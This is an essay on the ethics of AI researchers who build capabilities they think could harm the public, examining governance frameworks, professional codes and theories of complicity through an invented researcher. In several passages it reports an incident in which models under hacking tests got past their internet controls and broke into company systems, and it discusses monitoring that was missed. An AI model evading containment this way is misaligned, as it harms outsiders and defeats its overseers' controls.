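# The ethics of building an AI capability one believes could harm the public for a company that will sell it

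## The researcher's position and the choices available

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI and Anthropic. They pay researchers to do capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or do it better, whatever the use. Some of these researchers believe that what they are building could harm people outside the company, and they usually have no say over whether or when the company sells it. What they owe to the public, their employer and their colleagues is a question in professional ethics. Engineers and weapons scientists faced versions of it long before AI.

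Three features make the researcher's position difficult. First, the researcher contributes knowingly, and so lacks the excuse of someone who learns years later where a harmless-looking component ended up. Second, the people who might suffer, such as those at a hospital whose network an AI agent breaks into, have not agreed to the risk. Third, the decision to release belongs to managers who have revenue to earn and competitors to watch. If any one of these features were absent, the problem would be much easier. A researcher who controlled the release could wait, and if only informed customers bore the risk, an honest warning would address most of the concern.

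### Who decides what

The companies publish a good deal about who makes these decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, internal experts assess the risks of its models and draft a report, which colleagues comment on. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on the assessment and any plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. However, both must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk that other developers already create.

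OpenAI's arrangement is broadly similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The board committee became an independent oversight body in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the levels OpenAI itself judges acceptable. Some of this may have changed, since OpenAI was rewriting its main framework in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging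 Face* (2026).

Researchers at other developers probably face a similar situation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since Anthropic published the first one.

The owners have authority over the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That leaves public investors with 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out, so even together they cannot outvote the founders. Employees get a special class of share with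 votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, employees have some real collective power, but only when the founders side with them.

None of this gives the researcher who built the capability a vote on its release, but the researcher can influence the evidence. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full risk report, and any of them can object to it. At OpenAI, under rules the company announced after a security incident in July 2026, staff who respond to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives them authority over a running experiment, but the leadership still decides the launch date. At both companies, the people who make the final decisions on safety are also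 responsible for the business.

### What ties the researcher to the company

Salary is the simplest financial reason for a researcher to stay, but probably the weakest, since other companies will also pay for these skills. Equity is a stronger reason. It consists of company shares, or rights to shares, that an employee receives as pay and usually comes to own only after a set time, a process called vesting. A worried researcher who leaves before then gives up the unvested equity. Equity also makes the researcher richer when the company does well, which creates an ongoing incentive to conclude that the launch will be fine.

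Confidentiality terms are the third tie. They limit whom the researcher can consult, which makes it harder to find out whether the worry is sound. Researchers accused of breaking them can also lose their jobs. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. Some companies have gone further and used non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticising the company. Anthropic has promised in its policy not to use such terms in a way that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

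### Whether researchers really believe this

The best evidence that some AI researchers fear the capabilities they are building could harm the public is a report published on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem of controlling such models could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

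The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are not. The report therefore shows that a fair number of insiders hold the belief, but not what share of the staff they represent. Some state it under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) wrote in September, quoting an essay by his chief executive, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

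An incident in July 2026 also supports the worry. OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed early signs in late May, but that the leaders handling the first security response in July did not recognize their significance.

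Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), described OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others, so a researcher who notices a problem cannot assume that the people in charge know about it. The model chiefly responsible for the breach was for internal use only. It harmed outsiders before anyone had decided to sell anything, so a researcher who considers the risks only at launch may be too late. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, about models in general, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

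### The case of R

An invented case will keep the arguments comparable. Researcher R works at a frontier developer and has built a method that lets AI agents work unsupervised for days. The method runs in the laboratory, but the company needs more of R's help to turn it into a product. Its safety group makes recommendations and its executives decide, much as at real companies. The company wants to launch in three months, and R's equity vests in four. R thinks that launching as planned carries a 5% chance of serious public harm, and that spending six more months on safeguards, and so launching in month nine, would cut this to 2%.

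All of these numbers are made up. No one has measured the risk of such a product, and a real researcher would have a rough judgement instead of R's percentage. The figures are included because they make it necessary to draw some distinctions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a sense of what "serious" might mean. It covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

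R thinks the company should delay the product's release, not cancel it. R would still not consider the product safe after the delay, since a 2% chance of harm would remain. A colleague who wants all such work to stop will find R too accommodating, and some arguments for R's position would not support the colleague's.

Suppose that the harm, if it happens, costs H, and that the delay costs C, counting everyone who loses by it. The delay lowers the chance of harm by three percentage points. On a plain reckoning of expected costs it is worth having if

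0.03 × H > C,

that is, if the harm would be more than about 33 times as bad as six months' delay. If the harm is a disaster on the scale that OpenAI describes and the delay costs only some sales, R wins easily. If the delay also holds up medical research or leaves customers without better defences against hackers, the sum is closer.

### Why colleagues may disagree

A colleague might put the chance of harm at 0.5% if the company releases as planned and 0.3% if it delays (these figures are also invented). For this colleague, the harm would have to be 500 times as bad as the delay to justify waiting. R and the colleague can disagree about these two probabilities, which nobody can check before the launch, and perhaps about what the public loses by waiting, without either of them being careless or greedy.

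The colleague can cite evidence that customers may receive a far less aggressive model than the one R sees in the laboratory. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The behaviour itself can also be interpreted more mildly. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution while it worked out what it could do.

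R can answer from the same investigation. The hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a test it designed after the event. OpenAI also concluded that its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This supports R's belief that time spent on safeguards helps, though it hardly shows that six months would make a difference of three percentage points. The investigation is also particularly relevant to R's method, because OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes, and an agent that works alone for days has a lot of time to persist.

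The optimists have a serious case about the benefits. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. People who expect similar gains in medicine or energy will count every month of delay as a loss to the public as well as to the company. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, but called the present fears a distraction. Nvidia sells the hardware these models run on, so his opinion is weaker evidence than that of a colleague who has read the test results.

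R should not assume that managers always choose the earlier date. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Grande (2026) reported that when the leaders of both companies called for tighter rules in late November, they cited their own decisions to hold back models that fell short of their safety standards. Such decisions make it more likely that managers would consider an objection from R. But the companies made them in a year of public incidents, while R is asking for a delay before anything has gone wrong.

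### The options

R has seven options, listed here roughly in order of what they cost R.

1. **Comply.** R finishes the work and leaves the decision to the managers. R's pay and standing are safe, and the equity vests a month after launch.
2. **Object internally.** R writes down the estimate and the reasons for it and takes them to the managers and the safety group. Formal channels may help less than R expects. Anthropic's staff, for example, can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, but a launch that follows every step of the procedure and still seems too dangerous to R is not a breach.
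3. **Refuse the task.** R declines on moral grounds to prepare the method for release, and keeps the job if the company allows it. This is conscientious refusal.
4. **Move to other work.** R asks for a transfer, perhaps to safety research, meaning work intended to reduce the chance that an AI system causes harm. Someone else takes over the product, and R may give up seniority and a say in how it turns out.
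5. **Tell an external body.** R takes the concern to a regulator, or to an external evaluator, an independent organisation that tests a company's models or checks its safety practices. If the company has not authorised this, it is whistleblowing, and R may lose the job over it.
6. **Resign silently.** R gives up the salary, and the equity too if the resignation comes before month four.
7. **Resign publicly.** R leaves and explains why, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026. On top of the money, R may lose friends at the company and future employers in a small industry.

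The options are ordered by how much R would sacrifice, but the order is only approximate. A disclosure that ends in dismissal and a lawsuit hurts R more than a quiet resignation in month five. The order is also a poor guide to how far each option lowers the 5%. Silent resignation is a large sacrifice that may change nothing, while a well-argued memorandum takes R a few evenings and could affect the launch. R can combine several options, for instance by objecting first and refusing if the objection fails.

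The product launches in month three and the researcher's equity vests in month four, so resigning early enough to affect the launch means forfeiting the equity.

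## What professional codes ask of AI researchers

R's options have real drawbacks, and R may want some authority beyond private conviction, such as a professional code of ethics, before accepting them. Three such codes bear on R's case, and all put public safety first. They differ on whom R should warn and how much R may reveal, and none binds an AI researcher as strongly as medical rules bind a doctor.

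### The ACM Code

The code closest to R's work is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society of computing professionals. It is written for everyone who works in computing, including students, but only ACM members have committed to following it. ACM offers it as a basis for ethical decisions and warns that it is "not an algorithm" for solving ethical problems.

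Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, matters most for R. Professionals who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as they can. If harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. Computing professionals must also report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders don't act on those risks, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. According to the principle, careless reporting can also do harm, so professionals should assess the situation before they report.

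Because of the word "any", signs of danger are enough for the first report, even if R is not sure of the 5%. The standard for going outside the company is much vaguer, because "may be necessary" leaves R to judge how large the risk must be, how long to wait for the leaders to act, and whom to tell.

Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2*, objected that the principle condones intentional harm too broadly, since the people responsible need not seek a justification from outsiders. The objection does not directly apply to R, whose method is not meant to hurt anyone. But the worry about people judging their own conduct also applies to the executives who will decide on the launch.

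Principle 2.5 asks for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the professionals responsible must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". They must also report to the "appropriate parties" any issue that might result in major risk. An agent that works alone for days seems to be the kind of system this principle was written for. However, the company could satisfy it by launching in month three and monitoring the product closely afterwards, so R can use 2.5 to argue strongly for monitoring but less strongly for delay.

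Principle 3.1 of the ACM Code of Ethics makes the public good the central concern in all professional computing work, from design through testing to deployment. The ACM directs it especially at leaders, but it counts anyone with influence in an organisation as a leader, which probably includes R. The principle does not settle disagreements about when to launch, because a colleague who expects early medical benefits from the product can put the public good first and still want to launch on time.

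Principle 1.7 requires professionals to protect trade secrets, business strategies and research data unless the information is evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's own rules or the Code. Even then, they may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". This fits awkwardly with the duty to report risks in 1.2, because a risk is not in itself a violation. R's company has broken no law and has followed its own procedure, so R would have to argue that the launch violates the Code, perhaps because the leaders know of a serious risk and refuse to reduce it. R could instead describe the danger in general terms and withhold the technical details, but a regulator might find such a warning hard to act on.

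### The IEEE and NSPE codes

IEEE, a large society of electrical, electronic and computing engineers, has a much shorter code. Its members agree to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code does not specify whom to tell, so telling a manager, a regulator or a newspaper would fit the wording. It has no clause on confidentiality or loyalty to an employer.

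IEEE members also promise to be honest and realistic in "estimates based on available data". If R is a member, R has to present the 5% as a rough judgement and explain where it came from. Members also promise not to retaliate against people who report a violation, which would bind any of R's managers who belong to IEEE.

The most specific rule about danger comes from the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). When someone overrules an engineer's judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property", the engineer "shall notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE makes this notice a duty, whereas ACM says only that whistleblowing may be necessary. Engineers must also refuse to complete or sign plans that don't meet applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw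 from the project.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on how the code applies to particular situations, has considered engineers whose warnings had no effect. In one case NSPE describes, an engineer believed a building might collapse, though not imminently. The engineer told the client and telephoned the county building official, who did not call back. In another, a town supervisor agreed to look into an engineer's warning but took no action. NSPE acknowledges there is no "black and white standard" for how far the engineer must go after that.

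Even so, these engineers are better placed than R. They can measure a building against written structural standards, and a county official has the job of dealing with dangerous buildings. R would struggle to name an accepted engineering standard for agents that work unsupervised for days, so the rule about substandard plans is of little use to R.

### Public safety and loyalty to the employer

NSPE's opening list of duties requires engineers to hold public safety paramount and to act for each employer as "faithful agents or trustees". Most of the time an engineer can do both, since an employer rarely gains when a structure fails. The duties conflict when the employer accepts a risk that the engineer thinks the public should not bear.

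The NSPE code tells engineers to hold public safety "paramount", but it also has two rules protecting the employer's information. One forbids engineers to reveal facts without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. The other forbids them to disclose confidential business or technical information without consent, and contains no exception for danger. The code has these rules because an absolute duty to put safety first would oblige engineers to reveal any business secret whose release might make the public slightly safer, and companies would soon stop sharing secrets with them.

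The Board of Ethical Review noticed the missing exception. According to NSPE, it decided in the case before it that engineers should read the first of these confidentiality rules together with the rule on endangered life, which states their primary obligation. The Board has elsewhere called public safety the code's "overriding value". The most natural reading is that a real danger to the public overrides confidentiality, while lesser worries do not. That helps an engineer who has found a cracked beam, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between R and the colleague who puts the chance of harm at 0.5%, because they disagree about whether there is a real danger.

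The ACM Code deals with the conflict mainly through procedure. Professionals must follow their organisation's rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it. The IEEE code has no loyalty clause, so its members face a conflict between the code and their employment contract.

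In 1975, IEEE tried to resolve the conflict between engineers' duties to their employers and to the public by filing a court brief. The case involved three engineers in a dispute with BART, the rail operator in the San Francisco area, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. IEEE's lawyers argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten term that the engineer will protect the public, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for doing so breaks the contract. Under that theory, protecting the public would be part of an engineer's duty to the employer, but the brief did not make the theory settled law.

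IEEE later gave its members less practical help. The same account, written in 2017 by members campaigning for more support, describes an ethics hotline that opened in 1996 and closed within two years. In 2005 the IEEE Board formally stopped its ethics committee from supporting members in disputes with employers. It is unclear whether that policy still stands. ETHW's *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, a profile of the campaigners on an engineering history site, can be read as claiming that the Board restored support in November 2017. However, an undated IEEE Spectrum article, *Nine Ways to Restore Ethics Advice and Support to Strengthen IEEE’s Tagline*, complains that IEEE has continued to deny it. Discipline has meanwhile become easier. The Institute (2021), IEEE's magazine for members, announced that people would have five years to report an ethics violation, up from two. R should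 therefore not join IEEE expecting it to step in if the company retaliates.

### Why professionals might owe more than other people

Anyone who can foresee that their work may injure strangers has some duty to take care. The codes also assign special duties to professionals, and those duties need a justification that applies to AI research.

Expert knowledge is the most direct one. R understands the method better than almost anyone, while a hospital that might suffer from its misuse cannot examine it at all. If R says nothing, the danger may stay hidden until it is too late. But R knows much more about how the agents behave than about what thousands of customers will do with them, and the colleague at 0.5% is an expert too. This knowledge supports a strong duty to tell people what one has seen, but it gives R much less of a claim to decide the launch date.

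A related argument holds that engineers have duties because of their role. The trade magazine Design World compares them with parents, who by becoming parents take on obligations to their children that nobody else has. The comparison shows that a role can create duties, but people broadly agree on what a parent's role is. The role of an AI researcher is only a few decades old, and people disagree about whether it includes protecting the public from the employer's product.

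Public trust is a good basis for the special duties of doctors and licensed engineers. Society gives them the exclusive right to do certain work, and in return they accept duties that other workers do not have. AI researchers have no such right. The public mostly does not know who they are, and people harmed by an AI agent may never have chosen to rely on it. Still, frontier developers publish safety frameworks partly to persuade governments and customers to trust them, and their researchers benefit from that trust through their pay and their freedom to work. A researcher who accepts those benefits while knowing that the trust is misplaced has at least a duty not to help maintain it.

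The philosopher Michael Davis, who sat on the task force for the 2018 ACM Code, bases the duty to follow a professional code on an agreement among practitioners. In his account of engineering, a profession consists of people in one occupation who voluntarily organise to earn a living by serving a moral ideal beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality demand. The code sets out what they may expect of one another. An engineer can more easily refuse to approve an unsafe design if other engineers would also refuse, so all engineers benefit from the arrangement. Someone who calls themselves an engineer but ignores the code takes that benefit without doing a fair share.

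ACM's president seems to have had a similar idea when she introduced the Code as "a contract among ourselves as professionals". But a contract needs parties who know about it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 105 American developers, each with at least five years' experience, about ACM. Only 51 were familiar with the society, and 39 of those knew that it had a code of ethics. AI researchers may be better informed than software developers in general. But if fewer than four in ten know that the code exists, R cannot assume that colleagues would also refuse because of it.

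The lack of licensing weakens professional codes in AI research. American states license engineers, and NSPE's code requires engineers to comply with the registration laws. An engineer who could lose a licence can cite that risk when refusing a manager's request, and most managers will respect it. AI researchers don't need a licence or a professional membership, and no body can bar them from the field. ACM can take remedial action against a member who violates its code, but a researcher who loses ACM membership can keep working.

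The lack of licensing for AI researchers weakens enforcement more than it weakens the duty itself. ACM wants computing to stand alongside medicine, law, teaching, the clergy and journalism, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). American journalists need no licence either, but nearly everyone in the trade knows they are expected to protect confidential sources, and most would think it wrong to expose one. AI researchers could develop a similar shared expectation without a licensing board, but they do not appear to have done so yet. Until they do, R's duty to speak up rests mainly on what R knows.

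### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara and colleagues also ran an experiment with the 105 professionals and 63 students from a third-year software engineering course. They asked each participant to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. They told 29 randomly chosen students and 49 randomly chosen professionals that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards.

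Everyone then read eleven short scenarios, seven adapted from questions on an online forum for programmers and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. For each, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The Code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario.

One scenario in the study involved software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's did when regulators measured its diesel cars' emissions. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. This is discouraging, because such software would violate the Code on almost any reading.

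The study could have missed a modest effect. On the scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals with the Code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those without it. That gap could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Members of the comparison group had also heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to a general appeal. The participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, with no salary at stake. The researchers note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

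Knowing about a real scandal may matter more. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen case was willing to write the evasive software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not assign students to learn about the case, so those who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to follow the news.

In the scandal, Volkswagen's engineers did what R would do under the second option. They objected to their managers but did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the cars went on polluting.

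A code might still help in a way this experiment could not detect. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, ACM's president quoted a young programmer who said he now knew what to tell his boss "if he asks me to do something like that again". The programmer, much like R, already had an objection, and the Code gave him a respectable way to state it.

### Oaths for scientists

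Some scientists and philosophers have wanted a more personal commitment than a code. In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that science students make a pledge modelled on doctors' Hippocratic oath. They would promise to help knowledge grow, to respect teachers and fellow scientists, and to put loyalty to humanity above both. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project, took up the idea in his Nobel Peace Prize speech in 1995. He later endorsed a student group's pledge, which includes the promise "I will not use my education for any purpose intended to harm human beings".

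An oath would fix one defect of the codes, since anyone who swears it has clearly agreed to it. The biologist John Sulston hoped that it might also protect scientists from employers who wanted them to be less than truthful. But opponents at a 2000 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that an oath might improve scientists' image without changing their behaviour, that people could use it to suppress research such as stem cell work, and that scientists would never agree on its wording. Some also held that creating knowledge is separate from using it. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn later argued similarly that any knowledge can be misused, and saw no need for an oath.

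Someone who publishes a theorem can fairly argue that knowledge is separate from its use. That defence does little for R, whose next task is to turn the method into a product for a known customer base. The objection about wording is more serious. The pledge that Rotblat endorsed covers intended harm but not a danger that people foresee and accept. Nobody at the company intends to harm anyone, so R could take the pledge and still finish the product on schedule. Popper's version does cover such a danger, since a risk to the public concerns humanity, but the colleague who wants an early launch for the sake of medical research could swear the same oath in good conscience.

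### What the codes mean for R

The codes require R to tell the company's managers and safety group about the risk, give the reasons for the estimate and admit how uncertain it is. All three codes also require disclosure of conflicts of interest, so R should mention the equity, even though the people R is telling probably hold some too. Under the ACM Code, R should seek peer review, which here means giving the colleague whose estimate is 0.5% a proper chance to find any mistake in R's estimate. R also may not distort the test results to make the risk look larger or smaller. Finishing the work in silence, R's easiest option, would violate all three codes.

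R may also refuse the task. Under the ACM code, a professional's ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". This sentence ends a principle about competence, so it may have been meant mainly for people who lack the skills for a job, but it refers to ethical judgement in general and R can fairly rely on it. None of the codes requires R to refuse unless the plans fall below an accepted engineering standard. R could object, lose the argument and carry on working without clearly violating the ACM or IEEE code.

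What R should do is less clear if the managers hear the objection and launch anyway. ACM leaves whistleblowing to R's judgement, and its confidentiality principle limits what R could hand over. R's duty to disclose danger under the IEEE code may or may not end with the report to the managers. The NSPE rule is stricter. It requires engineers who are overruled when life is endangered to notify any appropriate authority, and if the harm R fears could kill people, a 5% chance of it surely endangers life. R is probably not an NSPE member and may not know of an authority with the power to act. But engineers wrote the rule for employees in nearly this position, and R would need a good reason to think that AI researchers owe the public less.

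The three codes give no guidance on how to weigh a risk against the benefits of an earlier launch, or on when an employee should resign. Even if the managers grant the six months, R cannot use the codes to determine whether the remaining 2% is low enough, because none of them contains a threshold or a method for setting one.

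## Responsibility for harm that others cause with one's work

Suppose R reports the risk, as the codes require, loses the argument and finishes the product anyway. Two months after the launch, a customer's agent breaks into a hospital network and patients die. R did not set the launch date, run the agent or want anyone hurt. How much of the blame R deserves is a question about complicity, meaning moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that other people commit.

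### What counts as complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguish complicity from other kinds of involvement in wrongdoing in a summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017). People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause a wrong that someone else commits. A person whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past, is not complicit.

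In R's case, the executives who decide on the launch are the principals. R would also become a principal by helping to plan the launch or, for example, by helping to hide bad test results from the board. If R only finishes the product, R is a contributor.

Failing to prevent a harm is also different from contributing to it. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use the word "acquiescence" for knowing about a bad practice and allowing it without contributing to it. A researcher on another team who reads R's memorandum and keeps quiet acquiesces in the launch. That may be wrong, but the researcher has not supplied anything the product needs.

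Someone who published a harmless scheduling algorithm ten years ago, which the agents now happen to use, has contributed to the deaths through bad luck, because they could not have known this would happen. R does not have that excuse, because R wrote down an estimate.

R might say instead that the managers freely chose to launch. Some legal theorists have held that one person cannot, strictly speaking, cause another's voluntary act. Bazargan-Forward (2017) rejects this in the handbook chapter *Complicity*, using two examples. In the first, I ask a friend to kill my enemy, thinking there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In the second, I build a killing machine that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, I seem equally liable in both cases, although only the first death depended on another person's free choice. The managers' free choice therefore doesn't excuse R. But the person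 in these examples wants the enemy dead, whereas R doesn't want anyone to die, so R could still cite that lack of intent as an excuse.

Complicity also requires that someone else did wrong. If a criminal directed the agent at the hospital, the criminal did wrong. If the agent misbehaved without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the only human wrong may be the decision to launch, and R is then complicit only if launching at a 5% risk was wrong.

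### Kutz on taking part in a shared project

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), begins with two assumptions that most people make. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), these are that people are accountable for a harm only if something they did made a difference to it, and only for events they could control.

Kutz's main counterexample to the two assumptions is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a discussion with him, 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part, and the same number of civilians would have died if one fewer aircraft had flown. The assumptions imply that no crew member is responsible for the firestorm.

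Kutz replaces them with his Complicity Principle. Under it, if I intentionally take part in a wrong or a harm that a group brings about, I answer for what the other members do as well as for my own part, "independently of the actual difference I make". To take part, I need only intend to do my part in something we are doing together, and I don't have to want everything the group brings about. If I buy the wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, each of us is the sole author of one purchase, but we are both authors of the picnic.

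Two of Kutz's examples closely resemble R's situation. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working for the company, even if he is sceptical about its aims. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. If R says "I only do research", the same answer applies with more force, because R's next task is to turn the method into a product.

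Pauer-Studer thinks this answer relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves into believing that they only work in the lab. She asks whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given the aims that define the institution. A commercial company aims to succeed economically, so even a researcher who sincerely claims to have no part in selling things has misdescribed the job.

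Critics often complain that Kutz's principle makes everyone guilty of everything. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, reports the objection that under it one might reasonably blame a single airman for the destruction of a city. He answers that blame varies with how closely a person's job commits them to the harmful result. At the land-mine company, the vice-president for sales has to promote the mines and the engineer has to make them work, while the shipping clerk only has to get some boxes to their destination. Most people would blame the vice-president more than the clerk, even if the clerk worked twelve-hour shifts and the vice-president only dropped in occasionally.

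Kutz's principle applies less clearly to R than to the mine engineer, because the mines do what their makers designed them to do, whereas nobody at R's company aims at a break-in. Kutz does not apply the principle to motorists and climate change, because motorists are not taking part in a joint act of polluting. Lawson would extend it to anyone who knowingly contributes to a harmful collective outcome. R clearly shares responsibility for the launch on Kutz's version, but less clearly for the deaths, while on Lawson's version R shares responsibility for both. Lawson accepts that his version also makes every motorist slightly complicit in climate change.

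### Lepora and Goodin on weighing a contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating and contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to his troop's project without joining the troop. A person can likewise contribute to a wrong without participating in it.

They therefore set a lower threshold. A person is complicit if the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental and the person knows both that it contributes to an act and that the act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of these facts. Ignorance is culpable when the person could have found out and should have tried. The person need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, though some criminal lawyers hold that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed.

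A person who crosses the threshold has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* opens with a question that a young soldier asked Lepora in a war-torn country, according to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*. He asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer may have made her complicit even if it was the best one available. Lepora and Goodin call this kind of blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

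The amount of blame depends on four things. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the theory, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Responsibility combines how voluntary the contributor's act was with how much the contributor knew. Contribution covers how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm in the causal chain, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the contributor helped plan the wrong. Shared purpose is how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

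The formula multiplies everything else by responsibility, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint gets no blame. Someone who willingly sells the robbers the plans of the building gets some blame through the first half of the formula, even without sharing any of their aims. The second half oddly leaves out badness, so wanting a petty theft to succeed would add as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is. The formula is more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a way to calculate blame.

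### R, a safety researcher and a payroll clerk

R's responsibility is high because R acts voluntarily, can find other work, and knows what the method does and what might go wrong. The colleague who puts the risk at 0.5% may be much less to blame for identical work, if they reached that figure carefully. R's contribution is also large, because the company needs R's help to turn the method into a product, but it is some distance from the harm, because the executives and a customer both have to act first. Like the company, R wants the product to succeed, but R does not share its wish to launch in month three.

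Stanbury and colleagues discuss a doctor in a similar position, whose fertility clinic advertises unproven extra treatments and encourages its doctors to use them routinely. The doctor doesn't write the advertisements or sit on the board, but most of the extras need a doctor to provide them. A doctor who offers them is therefore complicit and owes some meaningful response, which might be to challenge the policy or play a smaller part in it. R owes at least as much. If *An ethical defense of safer supply* is right that supplying a key ingredient is enough for complicity even when other suppliers exist, R would still be complicit even if another engineer could have done the work.

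S, a safety researcher on the same model, builds a system to catch agents that misbehave. On Kutz's account, S is in much the same position as R, because both intend to do their part in bringing the product to market. That seems too harsh, and Lepora and Goodin's theory can explain why. S aims to prevent the harm, and S's work makes it less likely once the product is on sale.

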